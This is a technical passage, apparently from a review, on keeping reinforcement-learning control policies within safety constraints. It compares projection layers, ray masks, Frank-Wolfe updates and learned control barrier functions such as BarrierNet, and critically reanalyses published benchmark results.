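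A clearer fault in the same published table is that its A2C results for the correction loss on the energy task are identical to the TD3 results, including the standard deviations. Two different algorithms would not produce identical numbers by chance, so the correction loss effectively has no A2C result on that task, and the table above omits it.

The results on individual tasks weaken the claim by Markgraf and colleagues that penalties usually outperform the correction loss for random policies. The reward penalty was clearly better on the quadrotor, but the correction loss was far better on the pendulum at every weight. On navigation, both lowered the return, and the correction loss did less harm at three of the four weights.

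### Choosing the weight

The choice of weight would hardly matter if gradients were exact and the policy could set its output freely in each state. At an unsafe proposal, the gradient of the return has no component perpendicular to the boundary, so any positive weight eventually brings the proposal back, and a larger weight does so faster. With the squared loss on a flat boundary, each update multiplies the correction by 1 minus twice the product of weight and step size. If that product exceeds 0.5, the proposal crosses the boundary into the safe set, where the loss is zero.

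In real training, however, errors in the critic and updates from other states can push proposals outwards, so the weight must be large enough to counteract this. But noise in a random policy and smoothing in a penalty critic mean that a large weight makes the policy overcautious. The best weight therefore depends on the task and the algorithm, and no value in the tables works everywhere. With the reward penalty, TD3 did best with a weight of 2 on the quadrotor, 0.5 on navigation and 0 on the other two tasks.

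The scale of the reward gives a starting point for choosing the penalty weight. In the navigation task, the reward for a step lies between −1 and 0. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign in the exponent, but the negative returns imply it.) At a weight of 2, a correction of (0.5, 0.5) incurs a penalty of 1, which is as large as the penalty for the worst possible step. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.05. The right weight also depends on the units of the action. Expressing the same torques in numbers ten times as large makes the penalty a hundred times as large, because the correction is squared.

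The penalty critic's training loss can also help in choosing the weight. Markgraf and colleagues found that on the pendulum and the energy task, the loss was stable and interventions fell during training at every weight. On the quadrotor, this required one of the higher weights, while navigation converged best with a low one. The correction loss was the least sensitive to its weight on the pendulum and on navigation with TD3, where its average return varied by less than 3 points across a twentyfold range.

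## Other mappings and update rules that keep a gradient

A correction penalty adds a new signal to make up for the one the projection removes, but designers can also try to keep the original signal. Some replace the nearest-point projection with a mapping whose Jacobian has full rank. Others keep executing the projected action but either ignore the projection's Jacobian in the backward pass or train the policy by regression, which doesn't need that Jacobian.

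### Moving along a ray

Several of these mappings move each proposal along the straight line towards a chosen point $c$ inside the safe set. In the running example, let $c = (0, 0)$ and let each component of a proposal range from −2 to 2.

The simplest version, α-projection, stops as soon as the line reaches the safe set. The proposal (1, 1) still becomes (0.5, 0.5), and safe proposals stay the same. Every unsafe proposal on the same ray leads to the same action, so the Jacobian is zero in the ray direction. If the best action is (0, 0), a policy that proposes (1, 1) gets no gradient toward it.

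However, α-projection loses the gradient only in that one direction, even at corners. In the example with the extra limit $a_1 \le 0.2$, where the return is the negative squared distance to (1, 0), nearest-point projection left the policy stuck at the corner (0.2, 0.8). α-projection maps the proposal (1, 1) to (0.2, 0.2), where the critic's slope is (1.6, −0.4). The policy receives the gradient (0.08, −0.08), which turns the ray until the system executes (0.2, 0), the best safe action.

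To keep the ray direction as well, Kasaura and colleagues propose radial squashing. Let $b$ be the point where the ray from $c$ through the proposal leaves the safe set, and let $L = \lVert u - c\rVert / \lVert b - c\rVert$. The executed action is

$$\tilde u = c + \tanh(L)\,(b - c)$$

For the proposal (1, 1), $b = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $L = 2$. Since $\tanh 2 \approx 0.964$, the system executes (0.482, 0.482). The Jacobian there is

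$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.276 & -0.206 \\ -0.206 & 0.276 \end{pmatrix}$$

With squashing, a critic slope of (1, 1) reaches the policy as (0.071, 0.071), whereas nearest-point projection reduces it to (0, 0). Squashing keeps some of the slope because moving the proposal further out still changes the executed action. Moving the proposal from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) moves the squashed action from (0.482, 0.482) to (0.488, 0.488), but leaves the nearest safe action at (0.5, 0.5). If the best action is (0, 0), the policy with squashing therefore gets a gradient of about (−0.068, −0.068) and moves towards that action.

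The gradient can be very small even when the Jacobian has full rank. At the proposal (2, 2), the slope (1, 1) shrinks to (0.0013, 0.0013). Radial squashing also changes safe proposals, turning (0.5, 0.5) into (0.381, 0.381). The executed action approaches the boundary only as the proposal goes to infinity.

### Ray masks and gauge maps

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear version called the ray mask. It shrinks the set of possible proposals onto the safe set, so a proposal halfway from the centre to the edge of the square becomes an action halfway from the centre to the safe boundary. The proposal (1, 1) is halfway to (2, 2), so it becomes (0.25, 0.25). The safe proposal (0.4, 0.4) also changes, to (0.1, 0.1). Moving the proposal from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) moves the executed action to (0.275, 0.275), so the mapping keeps a quarter of the gradient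 signal along this ray at any distance.

The same map has a compact form in terms of the gauge, or Minkowski functional, of a set. With the centre at the origin, the gauge $\gamma_S(u)$ is the factor by which one must scale $S$ for its boundary to pass through $u$. If $A$ is the set of possible proposals, the ray mask is

$$\tilde u = \frac{\gamma_A(u)}{\gamma_S(u)}\; u$$

The point (1, 1) has a gauge of 0.5 for the square and 2 for the safe set, which again gives (0.25, 0.25). Walter and colleagues report that Tabas and Zhang (2022) also built a differentiable one-to-one map from Minkowski functionals and applied it to power systems.

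Stolz and colleagues require a convex safe set whose centre and boundary points the designer can compute. Walter and colleagues relax this to a star-shaped set, in which the straight line from the centre to any safe action stays inside the set. They prove that the Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, outside a tiny region around the centre.

They illustrate the weakened gradient with two concentric balls and conclude that the mask reduces the gradient only along the ray. That is true in spherical coordinates, but a policy normally outputs Cartesian components. In those coordinates, the mask multiplies the whole action by the ratio of the two radii, so the gradient shrinks equally in every direction. If the safe ball is a tenth as wide as the ball of proposed actions, a tenth of the gradient remains.

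Their hyperbolic ray mask is radial squashing, rescaled so that proposals at the edge of $A$ reach the safe boundary exactly. Their claim that it barely changes safe proposals is true only near the centre, since a proposal on the safe boundary moves about a quarter of the way inwards.

With any of these full-rank maps, the policy has to learn distorted commands. Under the ray mask, it has to propose (2, 2) to execute (0.5, 0.5), so the trained policy is unusable without the mask.

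### Outputs that are always safe

A network can also output coefficients that describe a safe action. The generator mask of Stolz and colleagues does this for zonotopes, with one weight between −1 and 1 for each generator. For example, the centre (0.25, 0.25) with generators (0.5, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) describes a rectangle that touches the line $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. A critic slope of (1, 1) gives the two weights a gradient of (0, 0.5), so the gradient component perpendicular to that line reaches the second weight.

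The mapping loses no direction of the action as long as the generators span the action space, even if there are more generators than action components. Every state must have the same number of generators because the network has a fixed number of outputs. Stolz and colleagues derive the policy gradient for Gaussian weights. These weights can fall beyond ±1, so an implementation has to clip or squash them, which makes the derivation only approximate.

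Vertex networks output a non-negative weight for each corner of a polytope, with the weights summing to 1, and the action is the weighted average of the corners. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights give (1/3, 1/3). Softmax weights are always positive, so the Jacobian keeps every direction of the action, but the action again reaches the boundary only in the limit.

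Kasaura and colleagues left ConstraintNet, a network of this kind, out of their benchmark because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of action components (a box in ten dimensions has 1,024) and because making the corners depend on the state is not straightforward.

### Smoothing the projection

The interior-point approximation that Gros and colleagues used in a proof can also serve as a mapping. In the running example, it minimizes

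$$\tfrac12\lVert a - u\rVert^2 - \tau \log(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the proposal (1, 1) becomes (0.415, 0.415), and 12.7% of a gradient normal to the boundary passes through. With $\tau = 0.01$, the executed action is (0.490, 0.490) and only 1.9% passes through. Smoothing preserves some gradient by keeping the action further inside the safe set, so it never makes the action unsafe, unlike a slack variable, which lets the action exceed the limit.

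With smoothing, the signal also fades more slowly with distance than with radial squashing. At the proposal (3, 3), smoothing with $\tau = 0.1$ passes on 0.8% of the normal slope, while radial squashing passes on about 0.002%. Smoothing requires a convex safe set with an interior, and it also shifts safe proposals, moving (0, 0) to (−0.085, −0.085) when $\tau = 0.1$.

| Mapping | Full-rank Jacobian | Leaves safe proposals untouched | Safe set |
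|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-point projection | No | Yes | Convex |
| α-projection | No, always loses the ray direction | Yes | Star-shaped, known interior point |
| Ray mask, gauge map | Yes | No | Convex or star-shaped, known centre and boundary |
| Radial squashing | Yes, but weak far outside | No | As for the ray mask |
| Generator mask | Yes, if the generators span the action space | Proposals are coefficients | Zonotope with a fixed number of generators |
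| Vertex network | Yes, with positive weights | Proposals are weights | Polytope with known corners |
| Interior-point smoothing | Yes | No | Convex, with an interior |

The full-rank entries hold wherever the derivative exists. Ray-based maps have kinks where the ray passes through a corner.

### Masks with random policies

For a stochastic policy, a one-to-one mapping also prevents probability from accumulating on the boundary. The executed action then has an ordinary density with the same score (the gradient of the log-density with respect to the policy parameters) as the proposed action. Stolz and colleagues conclude that for PPO, it makes no difference whether the ray mask is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment.

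Soft actor-critic also benefits because it can compute the entropy of the executed actions from the mapping's Jacobian. For α-projection, Kasaura and colleagues had to add separate entropies for the interior and the boundary, with an arbitrary relative weight.

The distributional mask of Stolz and colleagues removes the unsafe part of the policy's distribution and samples from the rest with a random walk. The correct score includes the gradient of the probability that an action sampled from the unmasked policy is safe. They could not compute this term for zonotopes, so they left it out, and they suspect that the resulting bias slowed convergence.

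Leaving out the term doesn't change the plain policy gradient if the advantages are exact, because the term is the same for every action in a given state and exact advantages average zero in every state. The effect no longer cancels when the critic has errors or when PPO updates repeatedly on the same data. For proposals from $N(2, 1)$ with the limit 1, moving the mean to 2.1 makes the simplified probability ratio 14.5% too low, which is a large error because PPO's usual range for the ratio is 0.8 to 1.2.

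Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with a method that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. They tuned each method separately and trained it with ten seeds. On average, the safe set filled 70% of the action space in a navigation task called Seeker, 28% for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions and 25% for a quadrotor moving in three. In the fourth task, a walking robot had a fixed limit on the combined effort of its six joints. The table gives average returns after training.

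| Method | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | Spatial quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

The masks clearly beat replacement in Seeker and Walker, but hardly differed from it on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues infer from the first three tasks that masks do better when the safe set is not too small. Walker does not fit that explanation, since its safe set fills only about 8% of the action space. Plain PPO's score on Walker is not very informative, because an episode ended whenever an action broke the limit.

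The experiments did not include nearest-point projection, so they do not show whether the extra gradient direction helps. PPO's update would not have used that direction anyway. The gains more likely come from how the masks distribute exploration over the safe set. On Walker, the ray mask took 2.7 times as long to compute as plain PPO, and the generator mask took 1.6 times as long. The distributional mask was not trained there because it took about 170 times as long.

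### Ignoring the projection in the backward pass

With a straight-through gradient, the agent executes the projected action, but the update passes the critic's gradient back to the proposed action unchanged, as if the projection's Jacobian were the identity.

In the running example with the best action at (0, 0), this update lets the policy reach that action. When the proposal is (1, 1), the critic's slope at (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 moves the proposal to (0.9, 0.9). After five steps the proposal reaches the boundary, and the ordinary gradient then moves it to (0, 0).

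Now suppose the best action is (2, 2) and the return is the negative squared distance to it. The slope at (0.5, 0.5) is (3, 3), and it never changes because the executed action stays the same. Each update adds 0.3 to both components. After 100 updates the policy proposes (31, 31), and further updates keep moving the proposal outward. The system still executes (0.5, 0.5), the best safe action. But if the task changed and (0, 0) became the best action, the policy would need 305 updates to get back to the boundary.

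A policy that can freely set its output in a single state can still find the best safe action, even though its proposals keep growing. Optimization researchers call this update dual averaging or lazy projection, and it converges when the return is concave, the safe set is convex and the step sizes are suitable. It also escapes the corner at (0.2, 0.8), because the unchanged slope keeps moving the proposal until it projects onto the other edge.

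Gros and colleagues warn that omitting the Jacobian biases the gradient, and this bias becomes serious when states share weights. Suppose a policy proposes the same action in two equally common states. In state A, the action's components can sum to at most 1 and the best action is (2, 2). In state B, the limit is 4 and the best action is (0, 0). With the correct gradient, the proposed action settles at (0.5, 0.5), because increasing the components further gains nothing in A and lowers the return in B. The returns are −4.5 in A and −0.5 in B.

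The straight-through gradient still includes the slope of (3, 3) from A, even though following it doesn't improve the return in A. The slopes from A and B cancel only at (1.5, 1.5), where the return in B has fallen to −4.5 and the return in A is unchanged. The total return drops from −5 to −9.

Walter and colleagues tried this backward pass, which they call passthrough, with the ray mask. They note that it gives correct directions if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, they write, the policy converges to the boundary point on the line from the centre to that action. This convergence holds if the return falls off equally in all directions.

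More generally, the executed action settles where the critic's gradient points along the ray. In the example where the best safe action was (0.1, 0.9), with a value of −0.9, radial squashing with passthrough approaches (0.25, 0.75), with a value of −1.125. Nearest-point projection with the same backward pass reaches the best safe action. A straight-through gradient therefore works better with the projection than with the ray mask, at least within a single state.

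### Frank-Wolfe policy optimization

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by computing a better safe action for each state and training the network to imitate it. They find that action with the Frank-Wolfe method, an old technique for constrained optimization that moves towards the most promising point of the allowed set. For each state in a batch, their algorithm does the following:

1. It projects the policy's proposal $u$ to the closest safe action $\tilde u$.
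2. It computes the critic's slope $v$ at $\tilde u$.
3. It finds the safe action $z$ with the largest value of $v^\top z$.
4. It moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\tilde u$ to $z$, which gives the reference action $\tilde u + \alpha (z - \tilde u)$.
5. It takes one gradient step on the weights to reduce the squared distance between the proposal and the reference action.

The critic trains on executed actions, as it would with a safety layer. The safe set must be convex, closed and bounded, or step 3 may have no solution. Safe proposals reach the system unchanged.

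Requiring both components to be non-negative bounds the safe set in the running example. The policy proposes (1, 1), the best action is (0, 0), and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a value Lin and colleagues used in several tasks. The slope at (0.5, 0.5) is (−1, −1), so $z$ is (0, 0) and the reference action is (0.475, 0.475). The regression moves the proposal toward the reference action, across the boundary and into the safe set. If the best action is (2, 2) instead, the reference action stays close to (0.5, 0.5), so the proposals do not grow without limit as they do with a straight-through gradient.

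Writing out the direction in which the regression moves the proposal shows where its strength comes from:

$$-2\,(u - \tilde u) + 2\alpha\,(z - \tilde u)$$

The first part equals the gradient step on a squared correction loss with weight 1. In the example, it contributes −1 to each component, while the Frank-Wolfe part contributes −0.05. The method therefore includes a correction penalty, which the safety layer in Lin and colleagues' comparison lacked.

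The convergence proof covers a simpler version with finitely many states, a separate action for each state and exact critic values. The step size is proportional to the improvement $v^\top(z - \tilde u)$ that the critic predicts, so updates stop when the critic predicts no improvement in any safe direction. Under smoothness assumptions, no update makes the policy worse, and the smallest predicted improvement so far shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates. The limit is a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

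The neural version uses a fixed $\alpha$ and has no such guarantee. Near an optimum, it keeps stepping towards distant points of the safe set even when the critic's slope is almost zero. Lin and colleagues also state that the neural version is equivalent to DDPG if there are no constraints. But step 3 has no solution in that case, so some other rule would have to limit the step.

### From a clear win to a crowded field

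In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, Frank-Wolfe performed best in every comparison. On the two-joint arm it reached a return of −4.76, compared with −7.25 for the next best method, the differentiable layer. On the running robot with a power limit it reached 6,513, compared with 4,874 for soft actor-critic with projection, and only 3% of its proposed actions broke the limit. In the communication network it reached 13,771, compared with 9,010 for a reward penalty.

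The comparison with the differentiable layer was uneven. To save time, Lin and colleagues updated the layer's policy only once every 50 steps on the bike-sharing and robot tasks, but did not restrict the other methods this way. Fewer updates may explain some of the layer's slow progress, including its near standstill in bike sharing. The near-zero gradients they measured are still good evidence that the problem exists.

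Kasaura and colleagues tested 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with a range of constraints and ten seeds each. The table shows average returns for three cases. The running robot has the same power limit as in Lin and colleagues' work.

| Method | Arm, TD3 | Arm, SAC | Runner, TD3 | Runner, SAC | Walker, TD3 | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on executed actions, slope taken at the proposal | −4.65 | – | 6,062 | – | 1,479 | – |
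| Filter in the environment, with penalty | 19.70 | 19.45 | 8,475 | 9,973 | 4,898 | 4,595 |
| α-projection | 18.46 | 18.97 | 9,165 | 9,646 | 4,071 | 4,268 |
| Radial squashing | 18.76 | 15.69 | 8,736 | 7,904 | 4,341 | 4,319 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 19.70 | – | 6,213 | – | 4,454 | – |

Frank-Wolfe scored about as much on the runner as it had for Lin and colleagues, but nearly every other method scored far more than before. Even the mismatched update in the first row, which had reached only 2,747 with DDPG, came close to Frank-Wolfe's score with TD3. Much of the original advantage seems to have come from weak baselines. On the arm, Frank-Wolfe was still the best TD3 method under most constraints.

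The benchmark results also give little support to the idea that a full-rank Jacobian determines performance. α-projection, which loses the gradient along the ray, beat radial squashing on the runner with both algorithms. With soft actor-critic, radial squashing did poorly under two constraints on the arm, and Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why.

Differentiable projection layers were too slow for the normal batch size on the larger robots, so Kasaura and colleagues reran three cases with batches of 16. On the runner, the layer with a penalty scored 7,306, about the same as radial squashing at 7,387 and α-projection at 7,245. On the walker, the same layer scored 3,292, below radial squashing at 4,013. The ray-based mappings needed much less computing time, which is a better-supported reason to choose them than their returns. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run,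 so they may overstate the performance of methods whose training is unstable.

### Safeguards inside a differentiable simulator

The Jacobian should matter most when the whole training signal consists of derivatives. Walter and colleagues studied this case with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), an algorithm that differentiates through a simulator. For the reward $r$ of one step, the gradient with respect to the proposal is

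$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial u} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde u} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \tilde u}\right)\frac{\partial \tilde u}{\partial u}$$

The first term in the brackets is the action's direct effect on the reward, and the second is its effect through the next state. Later rewards depend on the action through a longer chain of states and actions, so their gradients can pass through several safeguard Jacobians. Gradients can explode or vanish over long chains, so SHAC cuts the chain after a fixed number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the rest of the return.

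Walter and colleagues require a safeguard to return only safe actions and to have at least a generalized derivative everywhere. Ideally, it is also smooth, has a full-rank Jacobian, intervenes rarely and is quick to compute. The ray mask keeps the Jacobian at full rank but alters nearly every proposed action, whereas nearest-point projection alters only unsafe proposals but its Jacobian loses rank.

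They trained on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a building's energy system, with ten seeds each, and tuned the algorithms only in runs without a safeguard. The table shows average returns and, in brackets, the number of runs that never converged.

| Task and algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SHAC | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Pendulum, SAC | −14 (0) | −1,083 (0) | −424 (0) |
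| Pendulum, PPO | −596 (0) | −10 (0) | −12 (0) |
| Quadrotor, SHAC | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Quadrotor, SAC | −1,046 (0) | −338 (0) | −377 (0) |
| Quadrotor, PPO | −1,710 (0) | −402 (0) | −379 (0) |
| Energy, SHAC | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |
| Energy, SAC | −5,225 (0) | −150,179 (0) | −1,843 (0) |
| Energy, PPO | −2,739 (2) | −2,293 (3) | −339,006 (0) |

The quadrotor results for SHAC fit the theory best. The best actions in that task are mostly safe, so losing the inward gradient signal should reduce return, and the projection did reduce it more than the ray mask. On the pendulum, where any correction by the projection removes the whole gradient, two of ten runs with the projection got stuck, but so did one run without any safeguard. The averages exclude the stuck runs, so they hide the kind of failure a lost gradient would cause.

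Walter and colleagues conclude that SHAC still outperforms SAC and PPO on the two balancing tasks with a safeguard. For the quadrotor with projection, the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals of SHAC and SAC overlap almost completely. On the energy task, the ray mask greatly improved SHAC and SAC but made PPO fail. They attribute PPO's failure to the weaker signal along the ray, but PPO doesn't differentiate through the mask. The mask does shrink the effect of each change in the proposed action, which could slow PPO in a similar way.

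They also tested several changes to the safeguards with SHAC. Adding a correction loss made projection perform as well as training without a safeguard, though one pendulum run still got stuck, which they suspect was because the loss had too small a weight. Passthrough closed the ray mask's gap on the quadrotor, but two runs got stuck on the pendulum, one on the quadrotor and two on the energy task, where the best actions are not always safe.

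The hyperbolic mask alone produced worse policies than the projection on the balancing tasks, even though its Jacobian has full rank. With a correction loss, it gave the best safeguarded result on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged. Both results are consistent with the numbers for radial squashing, where the gradient along the ray is so weak far outside the safe set that the policy probably needs a penalty almost as much as it does with a projection.

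Another test compared two ways of finding the ray mask's centre. One fits a zonotope inside the safe set and masks every proposed action. The other draws a line through the set from the closest safe action, takes the midpoint and masks only unsafe proposed actions. The zonotope gave better final policies on the quadrotor (−251 against −432) and the energy task (−8,793 against −79,594). Walter and colleagues infer that smoothness matters more than intervening rarely. But the two versions also use different centres, so the test does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

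In their set-up, pendulum training took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask as without a safeguard, and 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with the projection. Most of the ray mask's extra time goes into finding the centre of a safe action set that is defined only by constraints on the next state. When the designer specifies the set directly, the centre is already known and the ray mask is much faster.

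## Learning the barrier function together with the policy

The mappings so far keep the safety constraint fixed, but training can also change the constraint when a control barrier function defines it. The barrier inequality contains three things that a designer may not know exactly: the coefficient $\alpha$, which sets how fast the system may approach the boundary, the function $h$ itself, and the model of the dynamics that predicts how $h$ will change. Walter and colleagues chose reachability analysis over barrier functions because a suitable $h$ is hard to find for complex systems and uncertainty is hard to handle. These difficulties are also the main reasons to try learning these parts from data.

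### The signal that reaches the filter

Take the system $\dot x = u$ with the limit $x \le 1$. With $h = 1 - x$, the barrier inequality becomes $u \le \alpha(1 - x)$, and at $x = 0.8$ it reads

$$u \le 0.2\,\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the filter turns proposals of 1 and 1.1 into the same executed action, 0.2, so the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is 0. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.1 raises the executed action to 0.22, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is 0.2.

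For a general system, write the inequality as $g^\top u \le b + \alpha h$. When it is the only active constraint, the derivative with respect to the limit derived earlier gives

$$\frac{d\tilde u}{d\alpha} = h\,\frac{g}{g^\top g}, \qquad \frac{dq}{d\alpha} = h\,\frac{g^\top v}{g^\top g}$$

where $v$ is the critic's slope at the executed action. The coefficient receives the part of the slope that the policy loses, scaled by $h$. This signal fades as the system nears the boundary, and it is zero in states where the filter does not intervene.

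The sign of $\alpha$'s gradient determines whether the filter loosens or tightens. If the critic's slope at 0.2 is 3, the gradient is 0.6 and $\alpha$ rises. If $\alpha$ reaches 5, the limit equals the proposed action of 1, so the filter stops correcting this state and the policy receives its own gradient again. If the slope is −3, $\alpha$ falls and the system slows down, even though the policy still proposes 1. A positive $\alpha$ can only lower the executed action towards zero, so if the best action is −0.1, the policy has to learn to propose it.

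An algorithm can also train $\alpha$ without differentiating the filter. The policy outputs $\alpha$ as an extra component of its action, and the critic learns the effect of $\alpha$ from data. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, describe a 2024 method by Sabouni and colleagues that works this way, and consider it sample-inefficient because no gradients pass through the optimization.

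The same reward signal is more dangerous when it reaches other parts of the filter. Suppose the filter also has a learned wall position $c$ and a learned allowance $w$ for unexpected drift towards the wall:

$$u \le \alpha\,(c - x) - w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $c = 1$ and $w = 0$, the derivatives at $x = 0.8$ are as follows.

| Learned quantity | Derivative of the executed action | Effect of training if faster motion earns more |
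|---|---|---|
| Coefficient $\alpha$ | 0.2 | The system approaches faster but still stops at 1 |
| Wall position $c$ | 1 | The filter lets the system pass 1 |
| Drift allowance $w$ | −1 | The filter assumes less drift than may occur |

Training the coefficient on reward is therefore safe in this system, but training the wall position and the drift allowance on reward would make them wrong in whichever direction increases reward.

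### When a positive coefficient is not enough

The first row of the table depends on ideal conditions. If the filter acts continuously and the model is exact, $h$ can never fall faster than the exponential decay

$$h(t) = h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

which never reaches zero. The same holds if $\alpha$ varies with the state or over time, as long as it stays finite. This is why many methods let a network output any positive coefficient. Each departure from these conditions narrows the choice.

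**Discrete time steps.** If the filter acts every $\Delta t$ seconds and holds the action in between, the remaining distance after one step can be as small as $(1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h$. With $\Delta t = 0.1$, the system is safe up to $\alpha = 10$. With $\alpha = 15$, the filter allows $u = 3$ at $x = 0.8$, which moves the system to $x = 1.1$, past the boundary at $x = 1$. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues use the discrete form of the inequality, in which the product $\alpha\,\Delta t$ becomes a decay rate $\gamma$. Their networks end in a sigmoid function that keeps $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

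**Limited actuators.** For the car from the first section, which can brake at 1 metre per second squared at most, the barrier $h = d - v^2/2$ works with every positive $\alpha$. Many learned filters start from the plain distance $d$ instead. To bring in the acceleration $a$, a high-order barrier function applies the inequality twice, with coefficients $p_1$ and $p_2$. The resulting limit is

$$a \le p_1 p_2\, d - (p_1 + p_2)\, v$$

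The car is 4 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the policy keeps proposing full acceleration. With both coefficients at 1, the filter never brakes harder than 0.74 metres per second squared. With both at 2, it allows full acceleration for the first 0.54 seconds, but a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.45 seconds.

Coefficients can also be too small. The guarantee requires $-v + p_1 d \ge 0$ at the start, so here $p_1$ must be at least 0.5. With $p_1 = 0.25$ and $p_2 = 1$, the filter immediately requires braking at 1.5, which the car cannot do.

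Suppose the true system is $\dot x = u + 0.1$, but the filter's model omits the drift of 0.1. If the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the system settles at $x = 1 + 0.1/\alpha$. This is $x = 1.01$ for $\alpha = 10$ but $x = 1.5$ for $\alpha = 0.2$, so the smaller, more cautious $\alpha$ causes the larger violation. Subtracting the worst possible drift from the limit on $u$ prevents the violation for any positive $\alpha$.

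When a system has several barriers, training their coefficients can leave no action that satisfies all of them. Suppose the system at $x = 0.8$ must also stay ahead of a cart at 0.7 that is moving forward at 0.3. With the coefficient $\alpha_2$, this second barrier requires $u \ge 0.3 - 0.1\,\alpha_2$. If both coefficients are 1, the only action left is 0.2. If training lowers the first coefficient to 0.5, the first barrier requires an action of at most 0.1 while the second still requires at least 0.2, so no action satisfies both. This conflict cannot arise if the constraint gradients are linearly independent and the actions are unlimited, but two barriers on a single action can never have independent gradients.

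Some methods train directly for feasibility. *Feasibility-Guided Learning for Robust Control in Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2019) selects the coefficients that keep the problem solvable as robustly as possible, and reports better results than gradient descent. In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Xiao, Cassandras and Belta learn an extra constraint from sampled states and enforce it with another barrier function. The added protection depends on how accurate the learned constraint is between the samples.

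### BarrierNet and imitation

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known filter with trainable coefficients. A network receives observations, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and outputs a proposed action and the coefficients of each barrier. A quadratic program then computes the executed action. Backpropagation carries the error to the proposed action and, through the executed action's derivative with respect to the limit, to the coefficients.

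Training imitates an expert controller, which supplies the correct action for each training state. The loss measures the distance between that action and the executed one, which limits the incentive to loosen the filter. If the expert executes 0.3 at $x = 0.8$, a squared loss raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.5 and stops there, whereas a reward for speed would keep raising it. But, as Dzhumageldyev and colleagues point out, the result can only be as good as the expert.

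However, imitation does not determine which part of the system learns the behaviour. If the expert executes 0.1, the network can match it by proposing 0.1, or by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 and proposing anything above 0.1. While the proposal is above the limit, only $\alpha$ gets a gradient, so training lowers $\alpha$.

The BarrierNet theorem states that the system stays safe if the coefficients are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change at a bounded rate as the observations change. This condition alone does not ensure that the quadratic program has a solution within the control limits, and the proof does not show that one exists. The theorem also assumes exact dynamics, continuous time and a starting state that satisfies all the intermediate inequalities. For high-order barriers, the exact constraint includes the rate at which $p_1$ changes. The experiments set this term to zero,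 so they implement the theorem only approximately.

In the first experiment, a car had to merge behind another while keeping a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. With a standstill distance of zero and the gap written as $z$, the barrier function is $z - 1.8v$, and the filter requires

$$1.8\,u \le v_{\text{lead}} - v + p\,(z - 1.8\,v)$$

The published formula mistakenly swaps the two speeds. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres behind one travelling at 18, $p = 1$ allows it to accelerate at 1.1 metres per second squared, while $p = 0.25$ requires it to brake at 0.56. Varying $p$ alone can therefore produce a wide range of driving styles.

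Xiao and colleagues trained ten BarrierNet models to copy each of two experts. The first, an optimal controller, followed the vehicle ahead at exactly the 1.8-second limit for part of the run. Models that copied it sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the filter acted only at discrete times. The second expert stayed clear of the limit, and all ten models that copied it were safe. An ordinary network without a filter violated the limit in some runs with either expert. The optimal controller took 30 seconds to compute its solution, while BarrierNet needed less than 0.01 seconds per decision.

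A second experiment used 100 recorded trajectories of a wheeled robot avoiding a round obstacle. BarrierNet followed the expert closely, while a filter with fixed coefficients intervened earlier and took a wider path. Both also avoided obstacles larger than the one in training, while the unfiltered network collided. The setup favoured BarrierNet because the expert was itself a barrier-function controller, which BarrierNet had the right form to copy. The researchers also concede that the fixed coefficients may have been poorly chosen. The experiment shows that trained coefficients can replace manual tuning, but not how much they improve on a well-tuned fixed filter.

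BarrierNet also requires the number of constraints to be specified before training. A car that meets a varying number of other vehicles would need spare constraints that it switches on when required.

### Coefficients for new environments

In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained only the filter. A standard linear controller drove a point towards a goal but did not account for an elliptical obstacle in the way. A network took the obstacle's position, size and orientation and the starting state as input, and set the barrier coefficients for the whole run. Training minimized the sum of squared distances to the goal by differentiating through simulated trajectories, so it needed neither an expert nor a critic.

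The network's last layer raises each coefficient to the lowest value that is valid for the starting state, like the 0.5 in the car example. Since the coefficients stay constant, the rate term that BarrierNet omits is zero here. A slack variable kept the quadratic program solvable during training, and the researchers removed it for the tests. Their proof covers one barrier and actuators without limits.

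They ran 200 tests in each of three settings and compared the trained coefficients with random valid ones. Lower costs are better.

| Setting | Random valid coefficients | Trained coefficients |
|---|---|---|
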